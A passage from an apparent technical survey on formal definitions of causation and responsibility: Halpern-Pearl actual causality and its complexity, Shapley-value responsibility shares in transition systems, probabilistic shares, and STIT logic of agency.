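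The original version gives a strange answer in a case that Mark Hopkins and Pearl raised. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Loading B's gun is a cause of death under the original version, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. The updated version strengthens part (b) to rule this out:

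(b, updated) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

Now the prisoner must die even if only part of the contingency holds. If C does not shoot and B behaves as B actually did, the prisoner lives, so loading B's gun is not a cause.

The modified version drops part (b) and changes part (a):

(a, modified) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w are the actual values of W

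Variables may be held fixed only at their actual values, which is enough to identify the first of two stone-throwers as the cause of a broken bottle. Part (b) is no longer needed because holding variables at these values changes nothing while X also keeps its actual value.

Under the modified version, neither company's dumping is a cause by itself when t = 50, but the two together are a cause, and each is part of it. Likewise, the causes of the 11–0 victory are the 462 sets of six voters, so every voter is part of a cause. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two. The reverse is not true. If t = 80, only A's dumping is a cause under the modified version. Under the older versions, whether B's dumping is also a cause depends on what A could have done. It is a cause if A could have dumped 50 kilograms, because B's 60 would then have made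 the difference, but not if A could only have dumped 0 or 100.

Verdicts also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If lightning and a dropped match both occur, and either would suffice to start a forest fire, each is only part of a cause under the modified version. But if the model has separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", one can hold the first two at their actual value of 0, and the lightning becomes a cause by itself. Halpern regards this as an advantage, since a modeller who includes these variables presumably cares how the fire started.

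Another of his examples is a problem for all three versions. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If one holds the poisoning fixed, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, although there would have been no poison without it. To avoid this, Halpern excludes contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened, such as the assassin adding poison without the antidote. The modeller must then rank situations by how normal they are.

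### The degree of responsibility

Under the original definition, each winning voter is a cause of the victory whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduce a number that tells the two cases apart. The degree of responsibility of X = x for φ is

dr = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables in W whose values one must change before X = x becomes decisive, subject to AC2. If X = x is not a cause, the degree is 0.

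| Result | Other votes that must change first | Degree of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

Voters on the losing side have degree 0. The degrees need not add up to 1, so the measure does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the agents. After a 6–5 vote, for example, each of the six voters in the majority has degree 1. The measure also depends only on the smallest set of changes, which is why Baier and colleagues prefer the Shapley value.

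Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame for agents who are uncertain about their situation. It is the average of the agent's degrees of responsibility in the situations the agent considers possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. In a firing squad of ten marksmen with one live bullet, the marksman who has it bears degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine bear 0. If each thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the bullet, each has degree of blame 1/10. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for a patient has degree of blame 0 for the resulting death if the calculation uses the doctor's actual beliefs, but the degree can be high if it uses the beliefs the doctor should have had. The definition doesn't specify which beliefs to use, and it leaves out intentions, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgements.

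### Where the extra quantifier comes from

An algorithm can test any one intervention quickly by solving the equations in order, but the number of interventions makes the problem hard. Under the original definition, AC2 has the form "there is a contingency such that for all subsets Z′ …", which is the Sigma-2 pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) credits Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz with proving that the problem is Sigma-2-complete. Eiter and Lukasiewicz also showed that if every variable has only two values, one can ignore the subsets Z′, which removes the "for all" block and makes the problem NP-complete. AC3 doesn't make the problem harder, because a cause under the original definition is always a single fact.

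The updated definition is harder to check for two reasons. Part (b) now also covers all subsets W′ of the contingency, so the "for all" block remains even when variables have two values. Some causes also consist of several facts, so the algorithm must check AC3 by showing that AC2 fails for every smaller set, which is a Pi-2 problem. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues introduce the class D₂^P for problems whose answer is "yes" exactly when a Sigma-2 condition and a Pi-2 condition both hold. They prove that checking causes under the updated definition is complete for this class.

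AC2 has no part (b) in the modified definition, so a set W and new values x′ are a short proof that AC2 holds. A smaller subset of the candidate cause that also satisfies AC2 is a short proof that AC3 fails. Checking AC2 is therefore in NP and checking AC3 is in coNP, and Halpern proves that checking both is D^P-complete.

| Version | Single fact, two-valued variables | Single fact, any variables | Set of facts |
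|---|---|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete | does not arise |
| Updated | Sigma-2-complete | Sigma-2-complete | D₂^P-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | NP-complete | D^P-complete |

Halpern's proof that AC2 remains NP-hard uses the freedom to choose which variables to hold fixed. For any logical formula ψ with variables X₁ to Xₙ, the proof builds a model in which a variable X₀ is 0, every other Xᵢ copies X₀, and Y = X₀ ∧ ψ, so all the variables are 0. To test whether X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0, one sets X₀ to 1 and chooses which of the other Xᵢ to hold at 0, and the rest become 1. Each choice corresponds to one truth assignment for ψ, and Y becomes 1 exactly if that assignment makes ψ true. So X₀ = 0 is a cause if and only if ψ is satisfiable.

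An algorithm can compute the degree of responsibility by querying an oracle on whether the degree is at least some value. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so about ten queries are enough for a model with 1,000 variables. Under the original definition, the problem is complete for FP^NP[log n] if variables are binary. This is the class of functions that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute with a logarithmic number of queries to an NP oracle. Chockler and Halpern prove the corresponding result for general models, with a Sigma-2 oracle. For the updated definition, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that the problem requires a Sigma-2 oracle if causes are single facts and a D₂^P oracle otherwise.

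Restricting the models can make the problem easier. Safety engineers use fault trees, which show how component failures combine through AND and OR gates to cause a system failure. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that checking a cause in a fault tree is NP-complete under the original and updated definitions but takes polynomial time under the modified one. In a tree with only AND and OR gates, repairing a component can never make another part fail, so holding other parts at their actual values never helps to prevent the system's failure. The algorithm can therefore repair the suspected components and see whether the system still fails. To check minimality, it leaves out one component at a time.

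For general models, *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) translates the check under the modified definition into a problem for SAT solvers, which are programs that search for assignments satisfying a logical formula. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) instead develops approximate algorithms with adjustable precision, because exact search can be difficult even in fairly small models.

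*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* counts its polynomial-time check for coalitions as an advantage over Halpern's definition, which leads to D^P complexity. But a causal model can be far smaller than a game tree, since it can describe a ballot with one variable per voter and a single equation for the result. The paper's other objection, which does not depend on input size, is that a contingency can include events that no agent controls, and that basing an agent's responsibility on such events is problematic.

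### Causes in model checking

In model checking, the variables in a causal model usually represent facts about the states of a system rather than agents' choices. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman use these variables to find which parts of a system matter when a model checker reports that a specification is true. Engineers already used a but-for test for this purpose, under which a specification covers a state if changing a given label there, such as "grant", would make the specification false. Many uncovered states can indicate that the specification is incomplete.

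The test fails when states back each other up. Suppose the specification requires only that some successor of the initial state has the label p. If two successors have it, neither is covered. If a hundred have it, none is covered either, but each state's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/100. A state with degree 1 is a single point of failure. A designer who wants every state to have at least two backups can require that no degree exceeds 1/3.

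To compute these degrees, Chockler and colleagues turn the model and the specification (a formula of the temporal logic CTL) into a Boolean circuit. The circuit's inputs are the state labels, its output is the truth value of the specification, and its size is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. They prove that computing the degree for such circuits is FP^NP[log n]-complete, but identify two easier cases.

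To decide whether an input's degree of responsibility is at least 1/k for a small fixed k, the algorithm tries every set of at most k − 1 other inputs. This takes time proportional to nᵏ for n inputs. With 1,000 inputs and k = 3, it has about half a million sets to try for each input it examines.

The second is a formula in which each variable appears only once. The degree then takes linear time to compute. Giving each occurrence of a variable its own name puts any formula in this form, but it can change the degree. If p, q and r are all true, p has degree 1 for (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r). After renaming, each copy of p has degree 1/2, because the other copy can still make the formula true. Chockler and colleagues argue that the renamed formula is the better model if the copies stand for processes that can fail independently.

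### Explaining counterexamples

For a computer chip, a counterexample may be a long table of signal values over many clock cycles. In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues use the original Halpern-Pearl definition to find the entries that caused the first failure. RuleBase PE, IBM's verification tool, marks these entries with red dots. In one example, a chip must not start a new transaction before the status of the previous one has arrived. One dot marks the start signal in cycle 9, because the specification would not have failed if that signal had been off.

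An entry can also be a cause without being decisive by itself. If a specification requires signals a, b and c to be on at all times and all three are off in the first cycle, switching on only one of them does not prevent the failure. Each is still a cause, because it would be decisive if the other two were on. The contingencies may change only entries whose values count against the specification.

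Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete even for a single counterexample. Engineers wait for the dots to appear on screen, so Beer and colleagues use a faster, approximate algorithm. Its running time is linear in the length of the counterexample and in the length of the formula. The algorithm works through the formula from the outside in. If an "and" fails, it collects the causes of each part that failed. If an "or" fails, both parts must have failed, so it collects the causes of both. For "always", it moves forward to the first cycle in which the condition fails.

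The algorithm can mark too many entries because it examines the failed parts of a formula separately. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (2009), a draft of the same work, gives an example. The specification requires a to stay on until a point from which b stays on until c comes on. In the counterexample, a is on in cycle 0 and every other signal is off throughout. The algorithm marks b in cycle 0, which is not a cause. Turning b on there could help only if b or c were also on in cycle 1, but then the specification would not yet have failed anyway, because a is on in cycle 0. Beer and colleagues report that the algorithm found the exact set of causes in their practical examples.

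## Responsibility as a share of the power to change the outcome

A list of minimal coalitions or actual causes identifies who could have made a difference, but it does not show whether one agent bears more responsibility than another, or how much more. The Shapley value gives each agent a number that measures how often adding that agent turns a failing coalition into a successful one. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which players gain by cooperating.

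*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* applies it to three guards and a prisoner. The prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Guard 2 does not know whether guard 1 loaded the gun, but guard 3 knows what the other two did. No guard alone can guarantee the prisoner's survival, but guards 1 and 3 can together, and so can guards 2 and 3.

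### From a game to shares

A cooperative game is a function v that assigns a number to every coalition. Here the number is 1 if the coalition has a strategy that meets the objective whatever the others do, and 0 otherwise. For the objective that the prisoner survives, v is 1 for {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, and 0 for every other coalition. If v is 0 for a coalition C and adding agent a to C raises it to 1, then (C, a) is a switching pair.

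With n agents, the share of agent a is

Shap(a) = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × (v(C ∪ {a}) − v(C)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions C that do not contain a. To see what the formula means, suppose the agents join a coalition one at a time in a random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of C join before a. The difference in brackets is 1 for a switching pair and 0 otherwise. The share is therefore the probability that a is the agent whose arrival makes the coalition succeed.

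The three guards can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Guard whose arrival makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Guard 3 has a share of 4/6, or 2/3, and guards 1 and 2 have 1/6 each. The formula gives the same result. The only switching pair for guard 1 is ({3}, 1), with weight 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6. Guard 3 has three switching pairs, with the coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, which contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The river with three factories has the same pattern of minimal coalitions, so factory A has a share of 2/3 and factories B and C have 1/6 each.

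If all the agents together can meet the objective, but it can fail when none of them cooperates, then exactly one agent makes the difference in each order. The shares therefore add up to 1, so at least one agent has a positive share.

The guards' shares stay the same if the objective is the prisoner's death. Guard 3 can guarantee the death alone, and guards 1 and 2 can guarantee it together, so guard 3 again makes the difference in four of the six orders. *Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) proves that this holds in general for games on graphs. In these games, a coalition can guarantee an outcome exactly when all the other agents together cannot prevent it. An agent that makes the difference in some order for one objective therefore makes the difference in the reversed order for the opposite objective. Forward shares thus measure both the power to bring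 about an outcome and the power to prevent it.

The formula also applies to a single play, where a coalition scores 1 if it contains a coalition that is backward responsible for that play. Suppose guard 1 loaded the gun, guard 2 did not fire and guard 3 killed the prisoner. Under strategic backward responsibility, guard 3 has the whole share, because guard 3 knew that not firing would save the prisoner. Under causal backward responsibility, guard 3 again has the whole share if guard 3 would have fired in any case. But if guard 3 would not have fired had guard 1 left the gun unloaded, guards 1 and 3 have half each.

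### Shares for the parts of a system

Mascle and colleagues treat the states of a transition system as players. Controlling a state means choosing which transition to follow from it. A coalition of states scores 1 if it can meet the objective while an opponent chooses the transitions at all the other states. An engineer can use the resulting shares to see which choices in a design matter most.

In one of their examples, a program repeatedly tests a server and its backup. In the state "check", it chooses which server to test. Each server has a state in which it either responds correctly or fails. After a correct response, the system enters the state "ok", where it can wait or start another test. The objective is for testing to continue forever with only finitely many failures. A coalition can guarantee this if it controls "ok" and at least two of the other three states. If it controls both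 servers, it can make every response correct, and if it controls "check" and one server, it can always test that server. If the states join the coalition in a random order, at least two of the other three join before "ok" half the time, so "ok" has a share of 1/2. The other three have 1/6 each. A state with only one outgoing arrow always has a share of 0, because there is nothing to choose.

The same method gives shares to agents that control several states. In *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, three controllers operate the switches outside a railway station with one closed platform. Alice can send a train to the open platform by herself, while Bob and Charlie must work together to do so. Alice's share is 2/3, and Bob and Charlie have 1/6 each.

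### Why average over all coalitions

The degree of responsibility 1/(k + 1) from the section on causes also has a version for coalitions, where k is the size of the smallest coalition that gains the power to change the outcome when the agent joins it. For each of the three guards, this coalition has one member, so all three have degree 1/2, although the prisoner cannot be safe without guard 3's cooperation. In the server example, "ok", "check" and both servers have degree 1/3.

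A state's degree of responsibility depends only on its smallest switching pair. Baier and colleagues object that a state with a single switching pair of size 3 then gets more responsibility than a state with hundreds of size 4. The Shapley value counts every switching pair. In a system with 100 states, one switching pair whose coalition has three members weighs as much as 24 whose coalitions have four, so hundreds of the larger ones outweigh it. Mascle and colleagues add that a state with many switching pairs depends less on what other states do and is therefore more powerful.

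The Shapley value is one of several power indices, which differ in the weight they give to coalitions of each size. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) defines a general power index by weights p₀ to pₙ₋₁, where p_k applies to coalitions with k members. The total weight of all coalitions that an agent can join must be 1. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Guard 3 changes the outcome by joining three of the four coalitions of the other guards, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4, while guards 1 and 2 have 1/4 each. These values rank the guards in the same order as before, but they sum to 5/4, so they are not shares of a whole.

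Dividing a whole also has the disadvantage that a voter who could have changed the result bears less responsibility if others could have changed it too, which seems odd. In the 6–5 ballot, each winning voter has degree of responsibility 1 but a causal share of only 1/6. In the 11–0 ballot, the share falls to 1/11. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* therefore treats the shares as a measure of relative responsibility within one game, and advises against comparing them across plays or models.

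### Engraving a failing run

After a failure, the investigator also knows what happened. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues illustrate this with a small railway. Switch s1 sends a train to s2 or s3, and each of those can send it on to its destination or onto an unfinished line, where it has an accident. Before the journey, any two switches can guarantee the train's safety but no switch can alone, so each has a forward share of 1/3. Now suppose a train went from s1 to s2 and then onto the unfinished line. It seems right that s2 bears more responsibility than s3, which the train never reached.

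The engraving construction introduced earlier fixes the observed choices outside the coalition. For a run ρ = ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂… and a coalition C, the engraved system has the arrows

{ s → t : s is not on ρ or s is in C } ∪ { ρᵢ → ρᵢ₊₁ : ρᵢ is not in C }.

For this to work, the run must always leave a given state in the same way. Baier and colleagues therefore use runs that follow a path into a loop and repeat the loop forever, without visiting any state twice before the loop repeats. Such a run exists for every violated objective they study.

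If C is {s1}, switch s1 can send the train to s3 instead, but nobody has observed what s3 would do. In the pessimistic reading, an opponent controls s3 and causes an accident there, so {s1} fails. The minimal successful coalitions are then {s2} and {s1, s3}. In the optimistic reading, s3 sends the train to its destination, so {s1} and {s2} each succeed alone.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
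| **Forward** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Backward, pessimistic** | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Backward, optimistic** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each reading has a drawback. The pessimistic one gives s3 a positive share even though it had nothing to do with the accident. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues defend this by arguing that s1 could have avoided the accident only with the help of s3, so the two naturally share responsibility. The optimistic reading gives s1 as much responsibility as s2, even though s2 could certainly have prevented the accident, while a diversion by s1 would have worked only if s3 had been set correctly.

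Once a run is engraved, reversing the objective no longer leaves the shares unchanged. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* points out that a run violating "never reach the bad state" satisfies the opposite objective and so is not a counterexample to it.

### Three problems and four kinds of objective

How hard it is to compute a share depends on how precise the answer has to be and on the kind of objective. Besides safety and reachability, Baier and colleagues consider two objectives about what happens infinitely often. A Büchi objective, written □◇F, contains the runs that visit the set F infinitely often. It can express the requirement that a server keep answering requests. A parity objective assigns every state a number, called its colour, and contains the runs in which the highest colour visited infinitely often is even. Büchi objectives are the special case in which states in F have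 colour 2 and all others have colour 1.

The table combines the results of Mascle and colleagues on forward responsibility with those of the two papers on backward responsibility. "In" means that only an upper bound is known.

| Problem | Forward or pessimistic, all four objectives | Optimistic, safety or reachability | Optimistic, Büchi | Optimistic, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the share positive? | NP-complete | P | P | in NP |
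| Is it above a given threshold? | NP-hard, in PSPACE | P | in PSPACE | in PSPACE |
| What is it? | #P-complete | P | in #P | in #P |

Problems in #P have whole numbers as answers, so the last row needs a small adjustment. Mascle and colleagues multiply the share by n! to get the number of orders in which the state makes the difference. Baier and colleagues count switching pairs instead.

Deciding whether a share is positive is the threshold problem with the threshold set to 0, so the threshold problem is at least as hard as the positivity problem. An algorithm can solve the threshold problem in polynomial space by examining the coalitions one at a time and keeping only a running total of their weights.

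### The cases with fast algorithms

Optimistic shares are easier to compute because the coalition's opponents have no choices. The coalition's side controls every state off the run, and each state on the run that is outside the coalition has only one outgoing arrow, so a strategy for the coalition determines a single path.

For reachability objectives, this means that every successful coalition contains a state that succeeds alone. Let s be the last coalition state on the coalition's path to the target. After s, the path never returns to the observed run, because it would then have to follow the run forever, and the run never reaches the target. So s can succeed alone, because the engraved run leads to s and the path leads from there to the target.

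A similar argument works for safety. On the coalition's safe path, let s be the coalition state that lies furthest along the observed run. The path must leave the run at s, since no later coalition state could turn it away from the bad state. If the path never returns to the run, s succeeds alone. If it does return, it must do so at s or earlier, because from any later point the run would lead to the bad state. State s can then take the same detour each time the run leads back to it.

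A state therefore has a positive share for these objectives if and only if it succeeds alone, so the algorithm needs to solve only one game for each state. If w states succeed alone, each has a share of 1/w, because the first of them to join in a random order changes the outcome, and each is equally likely to be first. All other states have a share of 0. In the railway example, w is 2.

For Büchi objectives, a state may matter even if it cannot achieve the objective alone. In an example by Baier and colleagues, the observed run goes through s0, s1 and s2 and then stays in s3 forever. The objective is to visit s2 or s5 infinitely often. One path leads from s0 through s5 to s1, and another leads from s1 through s4 back to s0. A coalition that controls both s0 and s1 can follow these paths in a loop and visit s5 infinitely often. A coalition that controls only s1 can still return to s0, but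 s0 then leads straight back to s1, as in the observed run, and the loop misses s5.

Baier and colleagues prove that all minimal successful coalitions with more than one member have the same general structure. The coalition's earliest state on the run, the bottom state, jumps forward by leaving the run, visiting F and rejoining the run further along. The run then leads to the coalition's latest state, the top state, which jumps back to an earlier point. If that point is still after the bottom state, other members jump back further until the run leads to the bottom state again. Each backward jump crosses some point on the run that no other member's backward jump crosses, since otherwise the coalition could do without that member. The coalition needs no second forward jump, because following the run leads to the same place and a Büchi objective does not forbid any state on the way.

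This shape makes it possible to decide in polynomial time whether a state s has a positive share:

1. If s is not on the run, the answer is no. If s succeeds alone, the answer is yes.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm tries s as the bottom state. For each possible top state, it forms a coalition from s, the top state and the states between them. It leaves out states that succeed alone and states that could make the forward jump in place of s. If the coalition succeeds, the answer is yes.
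3. The algorithm also tries s as a state that jumps back. For each choice of a bottom state, a top state and a point that s must cross, it adds all the states in between, except those that succeed alone, could make the forward jump or could jump back across the same point. If the coalition succeeds, the answer is yes.
4. If no coalition has succeeded, the answer is no.

Each coalition the algorithm tests is as large as it can be without making s unnecessary. Extra members never weaken a coalition, so the algorithm doesn't need to test the smaller coalitions inside it. The number of coalitions it tests for s grows at most with the cube of the number of states.

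Finding the size of the share may still take much longer, because it depends on all the switching pairs. Baier and colleagues describe a system with n steps and two interchangeable states at each step. A minimal coalition contains one state from each step, so there are 2ⁿ minimal coalitions.

The Büchi algorithm does not work for parity objectives because a coalition may need a second forward jump to avoid a state with a high odd colour. In one example, the successful loop has to bypass a state with colour 3. Deciding whether a state has a positive optimistic share for a parity objective is in NP, but the problem's exact complexity is unknown.

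### Why the other cases are hard

An agent has a positive share if and only if it belongs to at least one minimal coalition. The section on the power to prevent an outcome left open how hard this is to decide. For transition systems, the problem is NP-complete under forward responsibility.

The problem is in NP because an algorithm can check a switching pair by solving two games, one with the agent in the coalition and one without. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for parity games, but the certificate can include a winning strategy for each game. Once a strategy is fixed, only one side still has choices, and an algorithm can check the result in polynomial time. The same reasoning applies to game trees, where an algorithm can check a coalition in polynomial time, so the positivity problem is in NP and computing shares is in #P.

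Mascle and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard by reducing 3SAT to it. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies them all. Their transition system has two parts with a state s between them. In the first part, a path goes through the clauses in order and visits one literal (a variable or its negation) from each. It then passes through s into the second part, where it visits either xⱼ or "not xⱼ" for each variable before reaching the target.

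Every state also has an arrow to a dead end. An opponent who controls any state on a path can therefore block that path, so a coalition succeeds only if it controls every state on some path to the target, except possibly the target itself. Each literal in the first part also has a shortcut to its opposite in the second part. State s makes the difference to a coalition if there is a complete path through s and no path that avoids s by a shortcut.

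Suppose this is the case, and the path visits x₁ in some clause. The coalition can't contain "not x₁" in the second part, because the shortcut would then bypass s. Since the path needs one of the two, the coalition must contain x₁ there. The choices in the second part therefore make every chosen literal in the first part true, so the assignment satisfies all the clauses. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a coalition for which s makes the difference. So s has a positive share if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

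Pessimistic backward responsibility is NP-hard by the reduction from the forward problem described earlier.

To prove #P-hardness, Mascle and colleagues start from the problem of counting the assignments that make exactly one literal true in each clause. They adapt the transition system so that each such assignment corresponds to about the same number of switching pairs for s, with coalitions of about the same size. After some corrections, the number of assignments can be calculated from the share of s. A fast algorithm for computing shares would therefore also quickly solve a counting problem that is at least as hard as any in #P. This is why tools for larger models group states together or estimate the shares by sampling.

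More complex objectives also make it harder to decide whether a single coalition succeeds. For Rabin objectives, which combine conditions on what happens finitely and infinitely often, this problem is NP-complete, and deciding whether a share is positive is Sigma-2-complete. For formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for describing runs, both problems are complete for doubly exponential time, since checking one coalition already takes so long that trying every coalition adds relatively little.

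### Shares when the outcome depends on chance

A score of 0 or 1 is too coarse if no coalition can guarantee a good outcome, so Mu and Najib use probabilities. In their example of the two cars in snow, braking fails with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. Suppose neither brakes.

Mu and Najib score a coalition C by holding its members to the strategies they actually followed and letting everyone else try to avoid the crash. The score v(C) is the lowest crash probability the others can achieve.

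| Cars held to not braking | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| the first car | 0.6 |
| the second car | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.12 |

A high score now means that a coalition's behaviour made the crash likely, whereas before it meant that the coalition could have prevented the outcome. The Shapley formula gives

first car: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

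The first car has the larger share because it had a better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88, the difference between the probability of a crash when neither brakes and the probability when both do. Nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, since the cars could not have reduced the risk below that. If both cars brake and crash anyway, all four scores are 0.12 and both shares are 0.

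Mu and Najib prove that agents with identical contributions always have equal shares, and that an agent whose strategy never changes the probability has a share of 0. These properties concern fairness within the model, which takes each car's grip on the snow as given. If the second car slides because its owner neglected the tyres, the neglect lowers that car's share. A modeller who wants to hold the owner responsible for the tyres has to make their maintenance a choice in the game.

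Mu and Najib's logic has formulas stating that an agent's share of responsibility for an outcome is above or below a given number. The outcome must occur within a fixed number of steps, and strategies may depend only on the current state. To compute a share, the algorithm goes through the coalitions one by one. Fixing a coalition's strategies leaves a Markov decision process, a model in which the remaining players' choices and chance determine the next state. Standard methods find the lowest probability of the outcome in such a model in polynomial time. The number of coalitions is exponential, but the algorithm can reuse the same memory for each, so it needs only polynomial space. Model checking for the whole logic is therefore in PSPACE, the same upper bound as for the logic without responsibility.

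Agents may also consider responsibility when they choose their strategies. Mu and Najib model this by subtracting a multiple of an agent's share of responsibility from its expected reward. A car that saves time by not braking must then weigh that gain against its share for a possible crash. For reachability and safety outcomes, they show that computing a Nash equilibrium of this game also takes at most polynomial space.

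## Responsibility as seeing to it that something happens

An agent that could have prevented an outcome did not necessarily bring it about. When both factories pollute, A could have saved the fish, but its choice did not guarantee their death, because B might have held back. STIT logic can express both facts. Its basic statement is that an agent sees to it that something holds, meaning that the agent's actual choice guarantees it whatever the others do. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the logic in the 1980s, and computer scientists have since studied it as a way to specify how artificial agents should behave. Khaitovich writes in *Plan-restricted group STIT logic* that STIT's main advantage over other modal logics of agency is that it covers both actions and abilities. A single formula can therefore express that an agent could have done one thing but did another.

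### Worlds, choices and operators

In the original models, time branches, so many possible histories pass through the present moment, and the agents' choices narrow them down. If no formula refers to the future, one can ignore time and treat the histories as a plain set of possible worlds. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, prove that this simplification does not change which formulas are satisfiable.

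An agent's available choices divide the worlds into non-overlapping cells. The agent's choice determines which cell contains the actual world, but not which world in that cell is actual. The example of the river with two factories has four worlds, written 11, 10, 01 and 00. The first digit is 1 if A pollutes, and the second is 1 if B does. A's cells are {11, 10} and {01, 00}, and B's are {11, 01} and {10, 00}. The fish die only in 11.

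The models must also satisfy a condition called independence. If one picks any cell for each agent, the picked cells must share at least one world, so no agent's choice can remove another's options. Some situations seem to violate this. In the earlier example of the two drivers, a relative could poison the second driver, who would then be unable to drive. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, mention a reading that helps, in which a choice is an action the agent can try. Under this reading, the poisoned driver can still try to drive but fails.

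The formula □φ means that φ is true in all the worlds, so it holds whatever anyone does, and ◇φ means that φ is true in at least one. The Chellas operator [i] expresses agency, and [i]φ is true in a world if φ is true in every world in the same cell of agent i. In world 10, B sees to it that the fish live by holding back, because they live in both worlds of B's cell {10, 00}. A does not see to it, because its cell {11, 10} contains a world where they die.

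Under the Chellas operator, every agent sees to everything that is inevitable. If the fish died of a disease in all four worlds, [A]dead would be true even if A did not pollute. The deliberative operator, defined as [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ, excludes such cases by also requiring that φ could have been false.

### Responsibility in two formulas

Two ways of being responsible for φ now have short definitions:

agent i saw to it that φ: [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ

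agent i could have prevented φ: φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ

The second formula expresses counterfactual responsibility for a single choice. In world 11, neither factory saw to it that the fish died, but the formula is true of both because each could have chosen a cell in which the fish live in every world.

The reverse can happen in the river with three factories if A dumps its 20 kilograms and the others hold back. A saw to it that the fish died, because 20 kilograms is enough to kill them whatever the others do. But A could not have prevented their death, because B and C could have killed them without A. Under a definition based on the power to prevent, A would not be responsible for an outcome that it guaranteed by itself.

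The cell of a group J is the intersection of its members' cells, so [J]φ is true if the members' choices together guarantee φ. In world 11, the cell of {A, B} contains only 11, so the pair saw to it that the fish died. For the empty group, [∅]φ means the same as □φ.

The group operator can also express a but-for test. If Agt is the set of all agents, the formula φ ∧ ¬[Agt∖{i}]φ means that φ happened and that the actual choices of the agents other than i did not guarantee it, so a different choice by i might have prevented it. Schwarzentruber and Semmling, in *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, use this condition to define regret. An agent regrets φ if it wanted φ to be false and knows that φ is true and that the others did not see to it that φ.

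STIT is more expressive than the logics of strategic power, ATL and coalition logic. The ATL formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X φ corresponds to ◇[C] X φ in STIT. ATL combines possibility, choice and the next moment in one operator, so it can express only what a coalition is able to do. STIT has separate operators for these, so a formula can omit the ◇ and express what the coalition actually does.

### Checking a formula in a given model

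Checking a STIT formula is easy if the model is finite and lists every world. As with nested ATL formulas, the algorithm labels each world with the subformulas that are true in it, starting with the shortest. For dead ∧ ◇[A]¬dead, the formula for A's power to prevent the deaths, it starts with dead and ends with the whole formula.

1. The label "dead" goes on 11, and "¬dead" goes on 10, 01 and 00.
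2. The label "[A]¬dead" goes on 01 and 00, because the fish live throughout that cell. It does not go on 10, which shares a cell with 11.
3. At least one world now has the label "[A]¬dead", so "◇[A]¬dead" goes on all four.
4. The whole formula is true where both of its parts are, which is only in 11.

The algorithm evaluates each subformula in one pass through the worlds. For a group, it first sorts the worlds by the choices of the group's members, which adds little time. Model checking therefore takes polynomial time for both individuals and groups.

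Most research on STIT concerns satisfiability rather than model checking, because philosophers use the logic to find out which principles about agency hold in general. A principle is valid if it is true in every world of every model, or equivalently, if its negation is unsatisfiable. For example, an agent cannot see to an outcome that another agent could have prevented, because [A]φ → ¬◇[B]¬φ is valid for any two different agents A and B. By independence, each of B's cells shares a world with A's current cell. If A sees to φ, then φ is true in that world, so B has no choice that guarantees ¬φ.

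The formula [A][B]φ is also equivalent to □φ, so in the deliberative sense no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something. A manager who gives an order doesn't see to it that the employee obeys, as long as obeying is the employee's own choice. Holding the manager responsible therefore requires a different definition of responsibility.

### Satisfiability for individual agents

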